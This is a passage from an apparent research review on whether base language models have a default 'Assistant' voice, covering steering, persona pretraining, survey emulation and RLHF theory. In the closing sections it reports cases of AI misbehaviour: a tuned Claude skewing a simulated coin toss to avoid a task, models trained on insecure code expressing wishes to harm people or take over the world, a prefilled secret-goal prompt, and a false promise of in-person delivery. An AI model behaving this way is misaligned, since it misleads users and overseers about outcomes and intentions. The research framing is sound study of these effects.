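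Base models can also invent whole conversations with assistants they could not have known about. The experiment in *what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant* gave the base version of DeepSeek V3.1 a single sentence introducing a conversation between a human and Claude-5, GPT-5 or Grok-5, and generated fifty continuations for each name. Many were incoherent, and a few turned into stories or papers about AI. In one of the clearer conversations, the human asks GPT-5 how it feels and it replies, "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings". In another, set in Boston in 2017, GPT-5 says that it is conscious. The assistants in other continuations included tutors explaining pendulums, admirers of the user's pseudo-scientific theories, and villains from bad science fiction.

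The base model had evidently learned ChatGPT's stock phrases, but it had not learned a single assistant character. Even the word "GPT-5" left several characters possible, as "townsperson" would. This fits the mixture view, though some of the writers in the mixture are now chatbots.

The mixture formula also shows why these experiments reveal little about the default voice. Suppose chatbots wrote 2% of the texts in a model's mixture, and a prompt laid out as a conversation with an assistant is 49 times as likely in those texts as in any others. The prompt raises the odds that the model writes as a chatbot from 2:98 to 98:98, so it does so half the time. For an older model in which chatbots have a share of 0.1%, the same prompt gives odds of 49:999, or a probability of about 5%. The newer model is about ten times as likely to write as a chatbot with this prompt, but without it, the newer model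 would still write as someone else 98% of the time.

### Looking for the Assistant inside a base model

Another approach is to look for the Assistant in a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers at each token. Lu and colleagues had tuned models play 275 characters, including consultants, bards and ghosts. For each character they combined five descriptions with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers, and they recorded the model's average activity while it wrote them. They did the same for the model's ordinary Assistant. Leaving out answers in which the model did not fully play the part, they calculated

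Assistant Axis = average activity as the Assistant − average activity across the other characters.

For Gemma 2 27B, the researchers also fed the tuned model's answers to the base model. The main dimensions along which the characters differed were nearly identical in the two models. Base models therefore distinguish an analyst from a trickster much as tuned models do. But the base model was only processing text the tuned model had written, so this result does not show which characters it would produce by itself.

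To find out what the axis represents in a base model, the researchers took it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activity of the corresponding base models while those models generated text. This is called steering. The researchers started sentences with "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as", let the models finish them, and collected 400 continuations at each steering strength. Another language model then sorted the continuations into categories.

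As the steering grew stronger, the speakers became more like therapists and consultants, and fewer of them mentioned a spiritual or religious purpose. They more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits the traits of helpful humans already present in the base model, and that associations such as being an AI come from post-training.

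Both models came out after ChatGPT, so this is evidence against the stronger version of the view. If the Assistant were already their default voice, steering them towards it should often have made them speak as chatbots, but they mostly spoke as helpful people. The sentence openings may have contributed to this result, since "My job is to" sounds more like a person at work than a chatbot. An opening that suits both equally would be a fairer test.

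Moskvoretskii and colleagues used similar methods to study when traits form. They chose four: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Because a base model does not reliably follow instructions, they described a character called Alex who had the trait, or its opposite, and had the model continue a story about what Alex would do in some situation, such as finding a neighbor's wallet. They planned 100 continuations for each trait, and a second language model discarded any that were incoherent or did not show the intended behavior. The persona vector is then

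v = h₊ − h₋,

where h₊ is the model's average activity in the continuations with the trait and h₋ is the average in those with its opposite.

They repeated this at 17 points in the pre-training of OLMo 3 7B. Vectors could steer the model after the first 0.22% of pre-training, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Traits developed at different rates. The evil vector was about as effective by then as it would ever be, while the humorous one barely worked even at the end of pre-training. The researchers could not extract a vector until the model wrote coherent text, so the traits may form even earlier. They found similar results for another open model, Apertus 8B.

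The cosine similarity between the early vectors and the final ones, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was only about 0.3 at first and rose steadily. Vectors from early in pre-training could still steer the model in its usual chat format after each stage of post-training. OLMo 3's instruction data can't have created these traits, because it came in midtraining, which began trillions of tokens later.

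However, none of the four traits is the Assistant, and the method finds whatever character the researchers ask the model to write about. It finds an evil persona in OLMo 3 as readily as a sycophantic one, but that doesn't mean the model's default voice is evil. Similarly, finding a direction for helpfulness or for the Assistant shows that a base model can represent such a speaker, but not that it writes as one when the prompt doesn't indicate who is speaking.

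### Adding a persona to the training text

If the default voice depends on pre-training data, changing the data should change the voice. Some developers have removed or rewritten harmful documents. Others, including Tice and colleagues (2026), have added writing about well-behaved AI or specifications of how it should act. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) goes further by adding the desired speaker's own words throughout pre-training.

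The researchers began with a constitution, a written set of principles for the persona to follow. Another language model applied these principles to about 10% of the training documents, writing a short first-person reflection on each. A special marker for the assistant came before each reflection. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was not, so that the persona would not appear only in response to harmful material. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text.

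Minder and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. Some received the reflections throughout pre-training, some only in midtraining, some in both, and some not at all. They then gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning on conversations written in the persona's voice.

Models that had seen the reflections from the start followed the constitution best. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections, they ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the other models favored learning and creativity. They also chose the risky option less often than models that had seen the reflections only in midtraining, by about 4 percentage points for the smaller models and 19 for the larger ones, which had also trained on five times as much text. But seeing the reflections in midtraining was enough to make models better at resisting attempts to trick them into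 harmful answers.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between models and their training text, because the researchers controlled what the models learned from. A small amount of text can evidently shape the assistant that post-training produces, especially if the text appears from the beginning of pre-training. But the benefits shrank when the fine-tuning conversations did not match the persona, so the pre-training text did not determine the assistant's character by itself.

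The experiment also provides little evidence about how the base models write by default. The main comparisons were between fine-tuned models, and the reflections always followed the assistant marker. The researchers trained the models to predict the words after that marker but not the marker itself, so this training should not make a base model switch to the assistant's voice while continuing an ordinary web page. They have released the models and intermediate checkpoints, so others could test this more directly by giving the base models nearly empty prompts without the marker and counting how often the persona appears.

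## How base and tuned models compare when they answer in their own words

A base model's answer letters are weak evidence of anyone's opinions, but the model can also reply in ordinary sentences. If its survey answers are nobody's opinions, these replies should be spread about evenly over the possible answers, whoever the prompt says is speaking. If it writes as the average contributor to its training text, they should lean one way and change little when the prompt names a different group. If it writes as many people, they should vary as people's answers do, and the replies it writes as Democrats and as Republicans should differ roughly as real Democrats' and Republicans' answers do.

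### Interviews without answer options

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3 14B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3 32B. They used 59 questions from a September 2019 Pew survey of Americans on economic inequality. Each model answered without any description of the speaker, and then as a member of each of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with upper incomes. For a base model, an earlier exchange in the interview establishes the group. For example, the participant says "I am a Democrat" before the interviewer asks Pew's question.

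The researchers call this task emulation because the model answers many times, each time as one respondent, and its replies together form an opinion distribution. In a separate task, estimation, the model gets the answer options and outputs an estimate of the share of the group that would choose each one.

They measured errors with the Wasserstein distance, which OpinionQA also uses and which penalises near misses less, and with the total variation distance, which treats all misses alike:

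TVD = ½ Σ |Hᵢ − Mᵢ|,

where Hᵢ is the share of people who gave answer i and Mᵢ is the model's share. This is the share of the model's replies that would have to move to another option to match the people's.

Total variation distance and Wasserstein distance can disagree about whether a model is closer to people's answers than an even spread is. Suppose 40% of people strongly agree with a statement, 30% agree, 20% disagree and 10% strongly disagree, while a model's replies split 20/50/25/5. By total variation distance, the model does worse than an even spread, at 0.25 against 0.20. By Wasserstein distance it does better, at 0.25 against 0.50, because all its misplaced replies are only one step from where they should be.

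The table shows the average errors over the seven conditions. Lower is better.

| Model | Emulation: total variation | Emulation: Wasserstein | Estimation: total variation | Estimation: Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| OLMo 3 7B, tuned | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
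| OLMo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| OLMo 3 32B, tuned | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Even spread | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

In emulation, every base model came closer to people's answers than its tuned version did, in all seven conditions and on both total variation distance and Wasserstein distance. On total variation distance, the tuned models never beat an even spread across the answer options, and the base models beat it in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On Wasserstein distance, the base models beat it in 20 of 21. The base models usually got the general direction of opinion right, but often not the exact answer.

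Those 11 successes follow a political pattern. All three base models came closer than an even spread to the answers of Democrats and very liberal people, but none did for Republicans or very conservative people. This is partly because the conservative groups were more divided on these questions, so an even spread was close to their answers. But the base models' errors were also larger for Republicans (0.276 to 0.299) than for Democrats (0.237 to 0.260).

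### Differences between groups

An even spread of answers is the same for every group, so a better test of the "nobody" view is whether the model's groups differ from one another as the human groups do. For each of the 15 pairs of groups, Grief-Albert and colleagues measured how far apart the two groups' answers were, among people and in each model. They then compared each model's ranking of these distances with the human ranking using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was between 0.61 and 0.75 for the base models and between 0.35 and 0.59 for the tuned ones.

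Base and tuned models differed more clearly in the size of the gaps between groups. In the base models, the gaps were on average about 70% as large as in reality. In the tuned models, they were about twice as large as in reality, and Democrats and Republicans were closer to stereotypes. For example, if 20% of real Democrats would have to change their answers to match Republicans, the figure would be about 14% for a typical base model and 40% for a typical tuned one.

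The base models' result is hard to explain if their replies express nobody's opinions. It fits a mixture of writers in which a short label only partly overrides each writer's initial share, much as demographic prompting did in OpinionQA. However, the 70% is probably too high. Each base model gave roughly 80 usable replies to a question, and two batches of 80 drawn from the same even four-way split would differ by about 0.11 in total variation distance by chance. But chance would not make the model's ranking of distances resemble the real one. A more serious limitation is that four of the six groups are political, so the correlation may mainly show that the models can tell left from right on economic questions.

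The results also depend on the language model that sorted the replies into categories. It agreed only moderately with the human annotator, who was a member of the research team. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.66 overall and 0.72 for replies that both had placed in a category. Sorting errors could distort the tuned models' results more. Those models often repeat themselves, so misclassifying one stock reply would shift a large part of the distribution.

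Timing also adds error, because the people answered in 2019 but the models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025. A model that perfectly imitated Americans of 2024 would still miss some of the 2019 answers. The time difference affects both models in a pair, so it casts more doubt on the size of the errors than on the gap between base and tuned models.

### Describing the public instead of imitating it

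Post-training generally helped with estimation. The tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and OLMo 3 32B stated more accurate distributions than their base versions, while the two versions of OLMo 3 7B did about equally well. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the best estimates, with errors well below those of any base model in either task. Anthropic and other leading laboratories have not released the base versions of their models, so outsiders cannot check whether those would be better still at emulation.

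Emulation requires a model's answers to vary from one run to the next, whereas estimation requires one good answer. Suppose a model has learned that 60% of people support a tax. If it always gives its most likely reply, it will support the tax in 100 out of 100 interviews, overstating support by 40 percentage points. If a user instead asks what share of people support the tax, its most likely reply is "60%", which is correct.

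Grief-Albert and colleagues also offer an explanation based on the persona selection model. When a tuned model speaks as a Republican, it may be writing as the Assistant playing a Republican, so all its simulated respondents reflect one character's idea of what Republicans are like. When the model estimates percentages, the Assistant is answering a factual question, as post-training taught it to do. The researchers acknowledge a simpler possibility, that post-training makes outputs less random without involving any character. The prompts may also matter, because they told the tuned models to give "the response" that a person with a certain attribute would give, which could be read as a request for the most typical one.

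Base models have also learned a good deal about how opinions are distributed. Their estimates were at least as accurate as the even spread in most conditions, and OLMo 3 32B had a lower total variation distance when it stated percentages (0.223) than when it played respondents (0.274). Post-training therefore seems to make this knowledge easier to elicit rather than supply it.

### How much the answers narrow

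The tuned models' replies resembled one another in wording as well as opinion. Grief-Albert and colleagues took the first 25 words of each reply and calculated what share of the two-word sequences in a pair of replies appeared in both. The average was between 1.4% and 2.0% for the base models and between 14% and 24% for the tuned ones. This mode collapse persisted even though the researchers sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety.

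*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found the same narrowing in stories beginning "Once upon a time". The tuned models' stories varied much less in meaning than those of their base models, even when the prompt had the tuned models brainstorm ideas first or write several different stories at once. Larger tuned models mostly wrote less varied stories than smaller ones.

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) found that more varied answers do not always make a model more like people. The study used 10,000 answers to six World Values Survey questions from respondents in twelve countries. Each prompt described one respondent in about 60 words, covering age, country, religion and broad values, and asked for that person's answer as a number. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the people's, so a ratio of 1 means equal spread.

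The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.22, which means its answers were more spread out than people's. The score fell to 0.59 after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of turning the model into Tülu 3, and was between 0.60 and 0.64 after later stages. The share of answers that matched the real respondent's rose only slightly, from 50.3% to 51.2%.

Fine-tuning reduced the spread less in the five rich Western countries than in the other seven. The base model's scores were almost the same for the two groups (1.21 and 1.22), but the tuned model's were 0.81 and 0.43. Relative to the real differences among people in each country, the tuned model therefore made Kenyans or Indonesians seem much more alike than Australians or Germans.

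The base model's wide spread was probably in large part error. Ziaei always took the most probable answer, so the variation came from the descriptions of respondents and not from random sampling. Yet the model was right less often than the 52.6% it would have achieved by always guessing the most common answer to each question. The narrower spread after tuning is also partly a result of the method, since Ziaei calculates that the best possible single guesses from such short descriptions would have a spread of only about 0.31. The fall from 1.22 to 0.59 may therefore combine a real loss of diversity with fewer random mistakes.

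That defence is weaker for one question, which asks people to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. A version of Tülu 3 that Ziaei had trained further on survey answers chose 1, "never justifiable", for all 1,544 respondents. The average answer among real Kenyans was 3.44. Raising the temperature to 1 changed only 3.7% of the Tülu model's answers across the six questions and barely affected their spread.

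Ziaei's additional training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made the best-scoring model more accurate but its answers less varied. Training directly on human answers can instead make a model's answers more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) tested four models on three opinion surveys. Three of them initially gave less varied answers than people did on every survey. After training on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four came within 10% of the human level of variety on the median question.

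### Questions on which people disagree

If tuned models answer too uniformly, they should do worst where people are most divided. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a much larger scale, using 45 models and 20 datasets on subjects such as political attitudes, moral dilemmas and risky choices. The participants came from more than 130 countries. A model scores 100 if it matches people's answers exactly and 0 if it does no better than an even spread across the options. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9.

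In 13 pairs of base and tuned models, the effect of tuning depended on how much people agreed. On questions with near-consensus, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which on a two-option question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. On the most divisive questions, the base models did better. The correlation between people's disagreement and the gain from tuning was −0.94, but this was calculated from averages over groups of questions, and individual questions follow the trend much less closely.

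Hu and colleagues infer that instruction tuning improves a model's grasp of the task but makes its answers too concentrated. They tried to separate the two effects statistically. Tuning reduced the entropy of a model's predictions, which lowered its score by an estimated 1.7 points, while tuning's other effects added 6.5, for a net gain of about 4.7.

These results come from answer letters and stated percentages, not free text. The researchers took base models' answers from the probabilities of the letters, but asked tuned models to state percentages. SimBench therefore mostly compares what Grief-Albert and colleagues call emulation in base models with what they call estimation in tuned models. Some of the 6.5 points could come from this difference in method. When Hu and colleagues used letter probabilities for tuned models too, those models' scores fell sharply, in many cases far below zero.

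Base models may do well on divisive questions without any skill at imitation, because an even spread of answers comes close to the answers of any divided group. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 1.2 overall, is hard to tell from a model that always gives an even spread. There is better evidence for the other half of the trade-off, that tuned models become less accurate as people disagree more, even when the models state percentages.

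Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, avoided this difference in method by measuring the probability each model gave to the responses people had made. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. A typical task is to decide whether "airport" or "bunkpunk" is an English word. In almost every pair, the base model predicted people's responses better than its tuned version did.

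The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions. But in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, because the tuned models did not improve as much as the base models. Overconfidence does not fully explain the gap. If tuning only made a model overconfident, its most likely response would stay the same and would match people just as often. The tuned models matched people less often, which suggests that post-training also changes which response is most likely.

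The same study gives less support to the idea that a description can make a model answer as a particular person. Adding details such as the participant's age, nationality and education barely changed how well either kind of model predicted their responses. This may be because the transcripts already include the participant's earlier responses, which could be more useful for prediction than age or nationality.

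### Tuning moves different models in different directions

Tuned models can end up with different views even when they all lose variety. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, had models choose between following a local custom and allowing someone's personal preference when the two conflict. At a dinner in India, for example, a guest can wait for the host to begin or start eating while the food is hot.

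Post-training made Llama 3.1 8B much more willing to allow the preference and Qwen3 4B slightly more so. It moved Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B towards the custom, Mistral most of all. When the prompt gave only the situation, the tuned Mistral allowed the preference in 0.02% of cases, against 33% for the tuned Llama. Borah and colleagues suggest that Llama's developers emphasized helpfulness to the user more, but they base this on short public descriptions of the training and do not claim to have shown the cause.

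The models chose between two options in random order, so a base model that favored one position would follow the custom about half the time. In that case, part of each shift could be a move from near-random choices to consistent ones. Even so, the tuned models settled on different answers from one another. This agrees with OpinionQA, where tuning moved OpenAI's models towards liberals but left AI21's mostly unchanged. The study also surveyed 200 people in five countries, but it compared their answers only with tuned models, so it can't show whether tuning moved any model closer to people's answers.

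### Style

Researchers can compare the style of base and tuned models without a survey or a second model to interpret the replies. For the *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček gave models the first 500 words of human texts and compared each continuation with what the human writer had written next. They scored both on six dimensions of style that the linguist Douglas Biber identified in 1988 from features that tend to occur together, such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns in stories.

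| Dimension | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, as in personal conversation | Informational |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Reference that depends on the situation, such as "here" | Explicit reference |
| 4 | Open persuasion | Neutral exposition |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot, as in speech | Integrated, as in edited prose |

People's style also drifts within a text, and the second parts of the English texts were noticeably more informational than the first. The researchers therefore divided each model's average shift on each of the six dimensions by a measure of how much the two human parts varied. They then combined the six results into one score by taking the length of the vector they form.

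The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human writers overall, with an average shift about as large as the difference between the two parts of the human texts. The older base model davinci-002 also did very well, especially on dimension 3, where most models moved strongly towards explicit reference. Most models also made the texts more informational and less abstract, while narrative style was easier to copy. Changing the temperature had no consistent effect.

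One of the human texts is a memoir whose author describes using the word "hope" as a kind of advance apology. The base Llama continues in the same plain, reflective voice. GPT-4.5, a tuned model, calls hope "brave, grounding, life-giving," piling up adjectives the author would be unlikely to use. The tuned version of Llama 3.1 imitated some texts well but failed completely on others, and its failed imitations got nearly the same scores whatever the style of the original.

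The overall score averages shifts in both directions, so a model that made half the texts much more formal and the other half much less formal could score as well as a perfect imitator. The researchers therefore also plotted individual texts. Those by davinci-002 had shifted fairly regularly, with no strong differences between genres. The researchers also compared two modes of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one for continuing text and one for chat. The chat mode shifted mostly in fiction, while its journalism and academic prose changed little. Both modes had been through some post-training, so this is only an approximate comparison of a base and a tuned model.

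Differences in the prompts may account for part of the gap. The base models continued the text without instructions, while the tuned models needed to be told to keep the same style and write at least five thousand words. When the researchers instead gave GPT-3.5 Turbo ChatGPT's long background instructions, its style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style with the short instruction. Some of what readers recognise as a tuned model's voice therefore comes from the prompt that tells it to act as an assistant.

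An earlier study, *Do LLMs write like humans?*, reached a similar result by counting individual features. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), Llama's base models imitated human text better than its tuned ones. Tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "smiling at the crowd", two to five times as often as people did, and GPT-4o used the words "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often.

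Llama 3.1 came out well after ChatGPT, but any chatbot text in its training data did not stop it from imitating human writers. However, 500 words of someone's prose reveal a lot about the writer, so the benchmark measures how well a base model can adopt a voice and gives little evidence of which voice it uses by default. The result may also be limited to English. Neither davinci-002 nor the base Llama produced usable Czech, and the researchers concluded that no base model they tried worked properly in Czech.

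## The case that post-training hides the earlier voices

Tuned models give less varied answers than base models, but the voices that seem missing may only have become rare. The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, supports this view. They credit the underlying idea to earlier writers, including Andreas, janus, and Shanahan and colleagues.

### What the persona selection model claims

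On this account, pre-training gives a model a distribution over personas. The distribution covers many possible characters for the Assistant, who might turn out to be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training supplies evidence about which character is the right one. A training example pairs an input x with an output y, and it raises the probability of characters who would answer x with y at the expense of those who wouldn't. In the notation of the mixture formula, this is Bayes' rule:

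P(w | examples) ∝ P(w) × P(y₁ | x₁, w) × P(y₂ | x₂, w) × …,

where w is a possible character for the Assistant. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the text of a conversation can affect which version of the Assistant appears. Marks and colleagues add that the Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. To predict the system, they recommend asking what the Assistant would do.

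The account allows for a model to learn new things in post-training. Nobody in the pre-training text knows the syntax Claude uses to call outside tools, so post-training has to teach it. Marks and colleagues describe this as the model learning that the Assistant knows the syntax. They don't claim that the Assistant character explains everything a system does, or that a system always stays in character.

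Post-training examples show how the Assistant answers a user. They contain little information about how a Victorian novelist writes or what a forum user thinks of a tax. If post-training changes only how the model represents the Assistant, the model should still be able to write as the novelist or the forum user when the text is supposed to be by one of them.

### What narrow training brings with it

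If training selects a character, a few narrow examples should also bring out that character's other traits. Marks and colleagues describe several experiments with this result. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, giving the number of US states as 38. When they trained a model to write insecure code, its output included wishes to harm people or take over the world. This did not happen when users in the training examples asked for insecure code, presumably because writing it on request suggests obedience rather than malice.

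Descriptions of a character can have a similar effect. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin.

A reader of Marks and colleagues objected in the comments that their account could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, the reader argued, so the account would also have fitted a model that stayed well-meaning after training on such code. A co-author replied that the code looked malicious because it added security holes for no apparent reason, and that outdated bird names are surely more typical of the nineteenth century than of today. The reader disputed the point about code but admitted that the bird names were harder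 to dismiss.

The rarity of malicious programmers also matters less when there are many examples. Suppose 99 programmers in 100 are careless and leave a security hole in half their programs, while the hundredth is malicious and always leaves one. After one insecure program, the odds are still about 50 to 1 that the programmer is careless. After twenty in a row from the same person, they are more than 10,000 to 1 that the programmer is malicious. The critic is still right that predictions made in advance would be more convincing than explanations after the fact.

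Marks and colleagues also point to behavior that developers probably didn't train on purpose. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock motive of dangerous AI in stories. This behavior most likely comes from the people and fictional machines in the pre-training text, although phrases like "our ancestors" could also come from example answers that people wrote for post-training.

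### Representations that base and tuned models share

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. An autoencoder trained on a base model usually works on its tuned version too, which suggests that the two models represent many concepts in the same way.

Some of these features respond both to the Assistant and to characters in stories. One is active when Claude 3 Sonnet faces an ethical dilemma and when it reads about somebody else facing one. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls the harmful behavior that narrow training can produce. It is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents.

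Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured how strongly their four persona vectors could steer OLMo 3 7B after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impolite vector's effect. The evil and sycophantic vectors weakened after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The final reinforcement learning stage changed little. The researchers conclude that pre-training creates the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". They also tested random and shuffled vectors to check that the vectors' content mattered.

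However, steering adds the trait from outside, so the experiment does not show that an ordinary prompt would lead the tuned model to write evil text. The four traits are also much broader than the voice of a particular kind of writer.

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) compared how three base models and their tuned versions process emotion. Keeman wrote 96 short scenes that imply an emotion without naming it, like a kitchen table set for two with one plate untouched. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity could distinguish these scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly in all six models. Keeman treats this as a test of the persona selection model, which predicts that base models already represent emotions. But because every score was near-perfect, the test could not reveal a difference between base and tuned models. It also doesn't show whether a model that recognises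 grief in a text would write like someone who is grieving.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of evidence may be biased in their favor. Features that a model keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features it learns in post-training, in which case researchers would mostly find the older ones.

Some features exist only in tuned models. In 2025 work that Marks and colleagues cite, Minder and colleagues put their share below 1%. Many of these features concern refusals, questions about the model's emotions, or chat template markers. A small share of features can still have a large effect, since a single refusal feature might influence the answer to every harmful request.

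### Why a penalty leaves every voice some probability

The mathematics of reinforcement learning gives another reason to expect the earlier voices to survive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises expected reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model. For each prompt x, the best possible solution is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rewrite the objective in terms of π*. It becomes

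β log Z(x) − β · D(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the model in training. The divergence D is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the objective is highest there.

An answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. This update has the same form as the persona selection model's, with exp(r/β) in place of the probability that a character would give the training answers. An answer's probability never reaches zero unless it started at zero, however low its reward.

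Suppose the reference model is a base model that writes in an Assistant's voice 2% of the time, and that any text in that voice earns 8β more reward than any text in another voice. Training multiplies the odds of the Assistant's voice by e⁸, or about 2,981, which raises them from 2:98 to about 61:1, a probability of 98.4%. The other voices share the remaining 1.6%, in the same proportions as before if they all earn the same reward.

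Now suppose the prompt is the first page of a diary, which makes the other voices 1,000 times more likely relative to the Assistant. The odds change from 61:1 in favor of the Assistant to about 16:1 in favor of the other voices, which are again more likely.

| Prompt | Assistant, before training | Assistant, after training | Other voices, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 2% | 98.4% | 1.6% |
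| Cue that favors other voices by 1,000 to 1 | 0.002% | 5.7% | 94.3% |

The example depends on several assumptions, starting with the size of the Assistant's advantage. If the advantage were 20β instead of 8β, training would multiply the odds by about 485 million, and a cue would have to favor the other voices by about ten million to one to make them as likely as the Assistant. The other voices would still have a nonzero probability, but hardly any realistic prompt would bring them back.

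Developers usually start reinforcement learning from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, which typically has no such penalty, and use that model as the reference. If fine-tuning has reduced a voice's probability to one in a billion, the penalty keeps it near that figure rather than its probability in the base model. Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum, and some methods let the model move far from its starting point.

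The formula applies to each prompt separately, and the example assumes that the Assistant's advantage is still 8β when the prompt is a diary. If training included diaries and strongly rewarded an Assistant's reply to them, the advantage could be larger. If training never included anything like a diary, the formula gives no prediction, and the outcome depends on how far the effects of training spread from conversations to other text.

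Finally, a cue has to shift the odds by the same factor before and after training. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) tested something close to this by comparing the effects of persona descriptions across stages of training. The effects generally kept their direction, but some changed more than others. A model could become more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to one attribute. Allowing a separate multiplier for each attribute and task improved predictions most clearly in OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5. Support for this varied across the other models.

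In the diary example, if training shrank the cue's effect on the log-odds to 60% of its former size, the factor of 1,000 would become about 63, and the Assistant and the other voices would be almost equally likely. The formula therefore supports the idea that earlier voices survive, but it can't predict how hard they are to bring back in a real model.

### Tuned models without a chat template

Post-training mostly uses conversations formatted with a chat template, so removing the template is a simple way to change the context. Kwon and Zou did this with 16 tuned models from four families. They wrote 36 short openings that named no topic, such as "Actually," or a punctuation mark, and sampled 16,000 texts from each model at temperature 1.

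The texts covered subjects including law, cooking, archaeology and fashion. A language model sorted them by subject, and the 123 subjects with at least 50 texts each made up 98.6% of the collection. With the template, by contrast, an opening such as "Let's think step by step." often produced a question about what the user wanted to think through.

Kwon and Zou also asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the template, the models mostly described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, they also described it as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. The models' parameters were identical in both conditions, so post-training had not erased the less common metaphors.

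This supports the idea that the Assistant hides a more varied base model, and it agrees with Šekrst's finding that OLMo 2 spoke of itself as an AI much less often without its template. But the study included no base models, so the texts may be varied and still cover much less than the base models would. Base versions of some of these models are public, including Llama 3.1 405B, so researchers could make the comparison.

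Other results suggest that post-training affects text outside conversations too. More than half of GPT-OSS's texts were about programming or mathematics, and another language model rated 68.2% of the programming texts advanced or expert. These texts look more like the problems developers use in reinforcement learning than like a cross-section of web writing. The mix could also come from pre-training data with a lot of code, and Kwon and Zou do not separate the two explanations.

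The models also kept some of the Assistant's phrases. About 6.8% of the texts became repetitive. Of those, around 27% of GPT-OSS's and 28% of Qwen's contained phrases such as "let me know" or "feel free to", compared with 0.6% of DeepSeek's. Some of these phrases may come from chatbot text in pre-training, and only a comparison with base models could rule that out.

Marks and colleagues write that, in their experience, the text Claude produces outside conversations looks very similar to a base model's. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat formatting, it continued the sentence as part of a data file from Jupyter, a programming tool, instead of writing a poem. Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that even in conversation, a chatbot asked to repeat one word many times can eventually start producing something like pre-training text.

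But Marks and colleagues also found an exception. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's side of a conversation in which the user tosses a coin to choose the Assistant's task. Heads meant a probability problem, which Claude prefers, and tails meant a request to help poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Its base model typically gave each outcome about 50% over many versions of the test.

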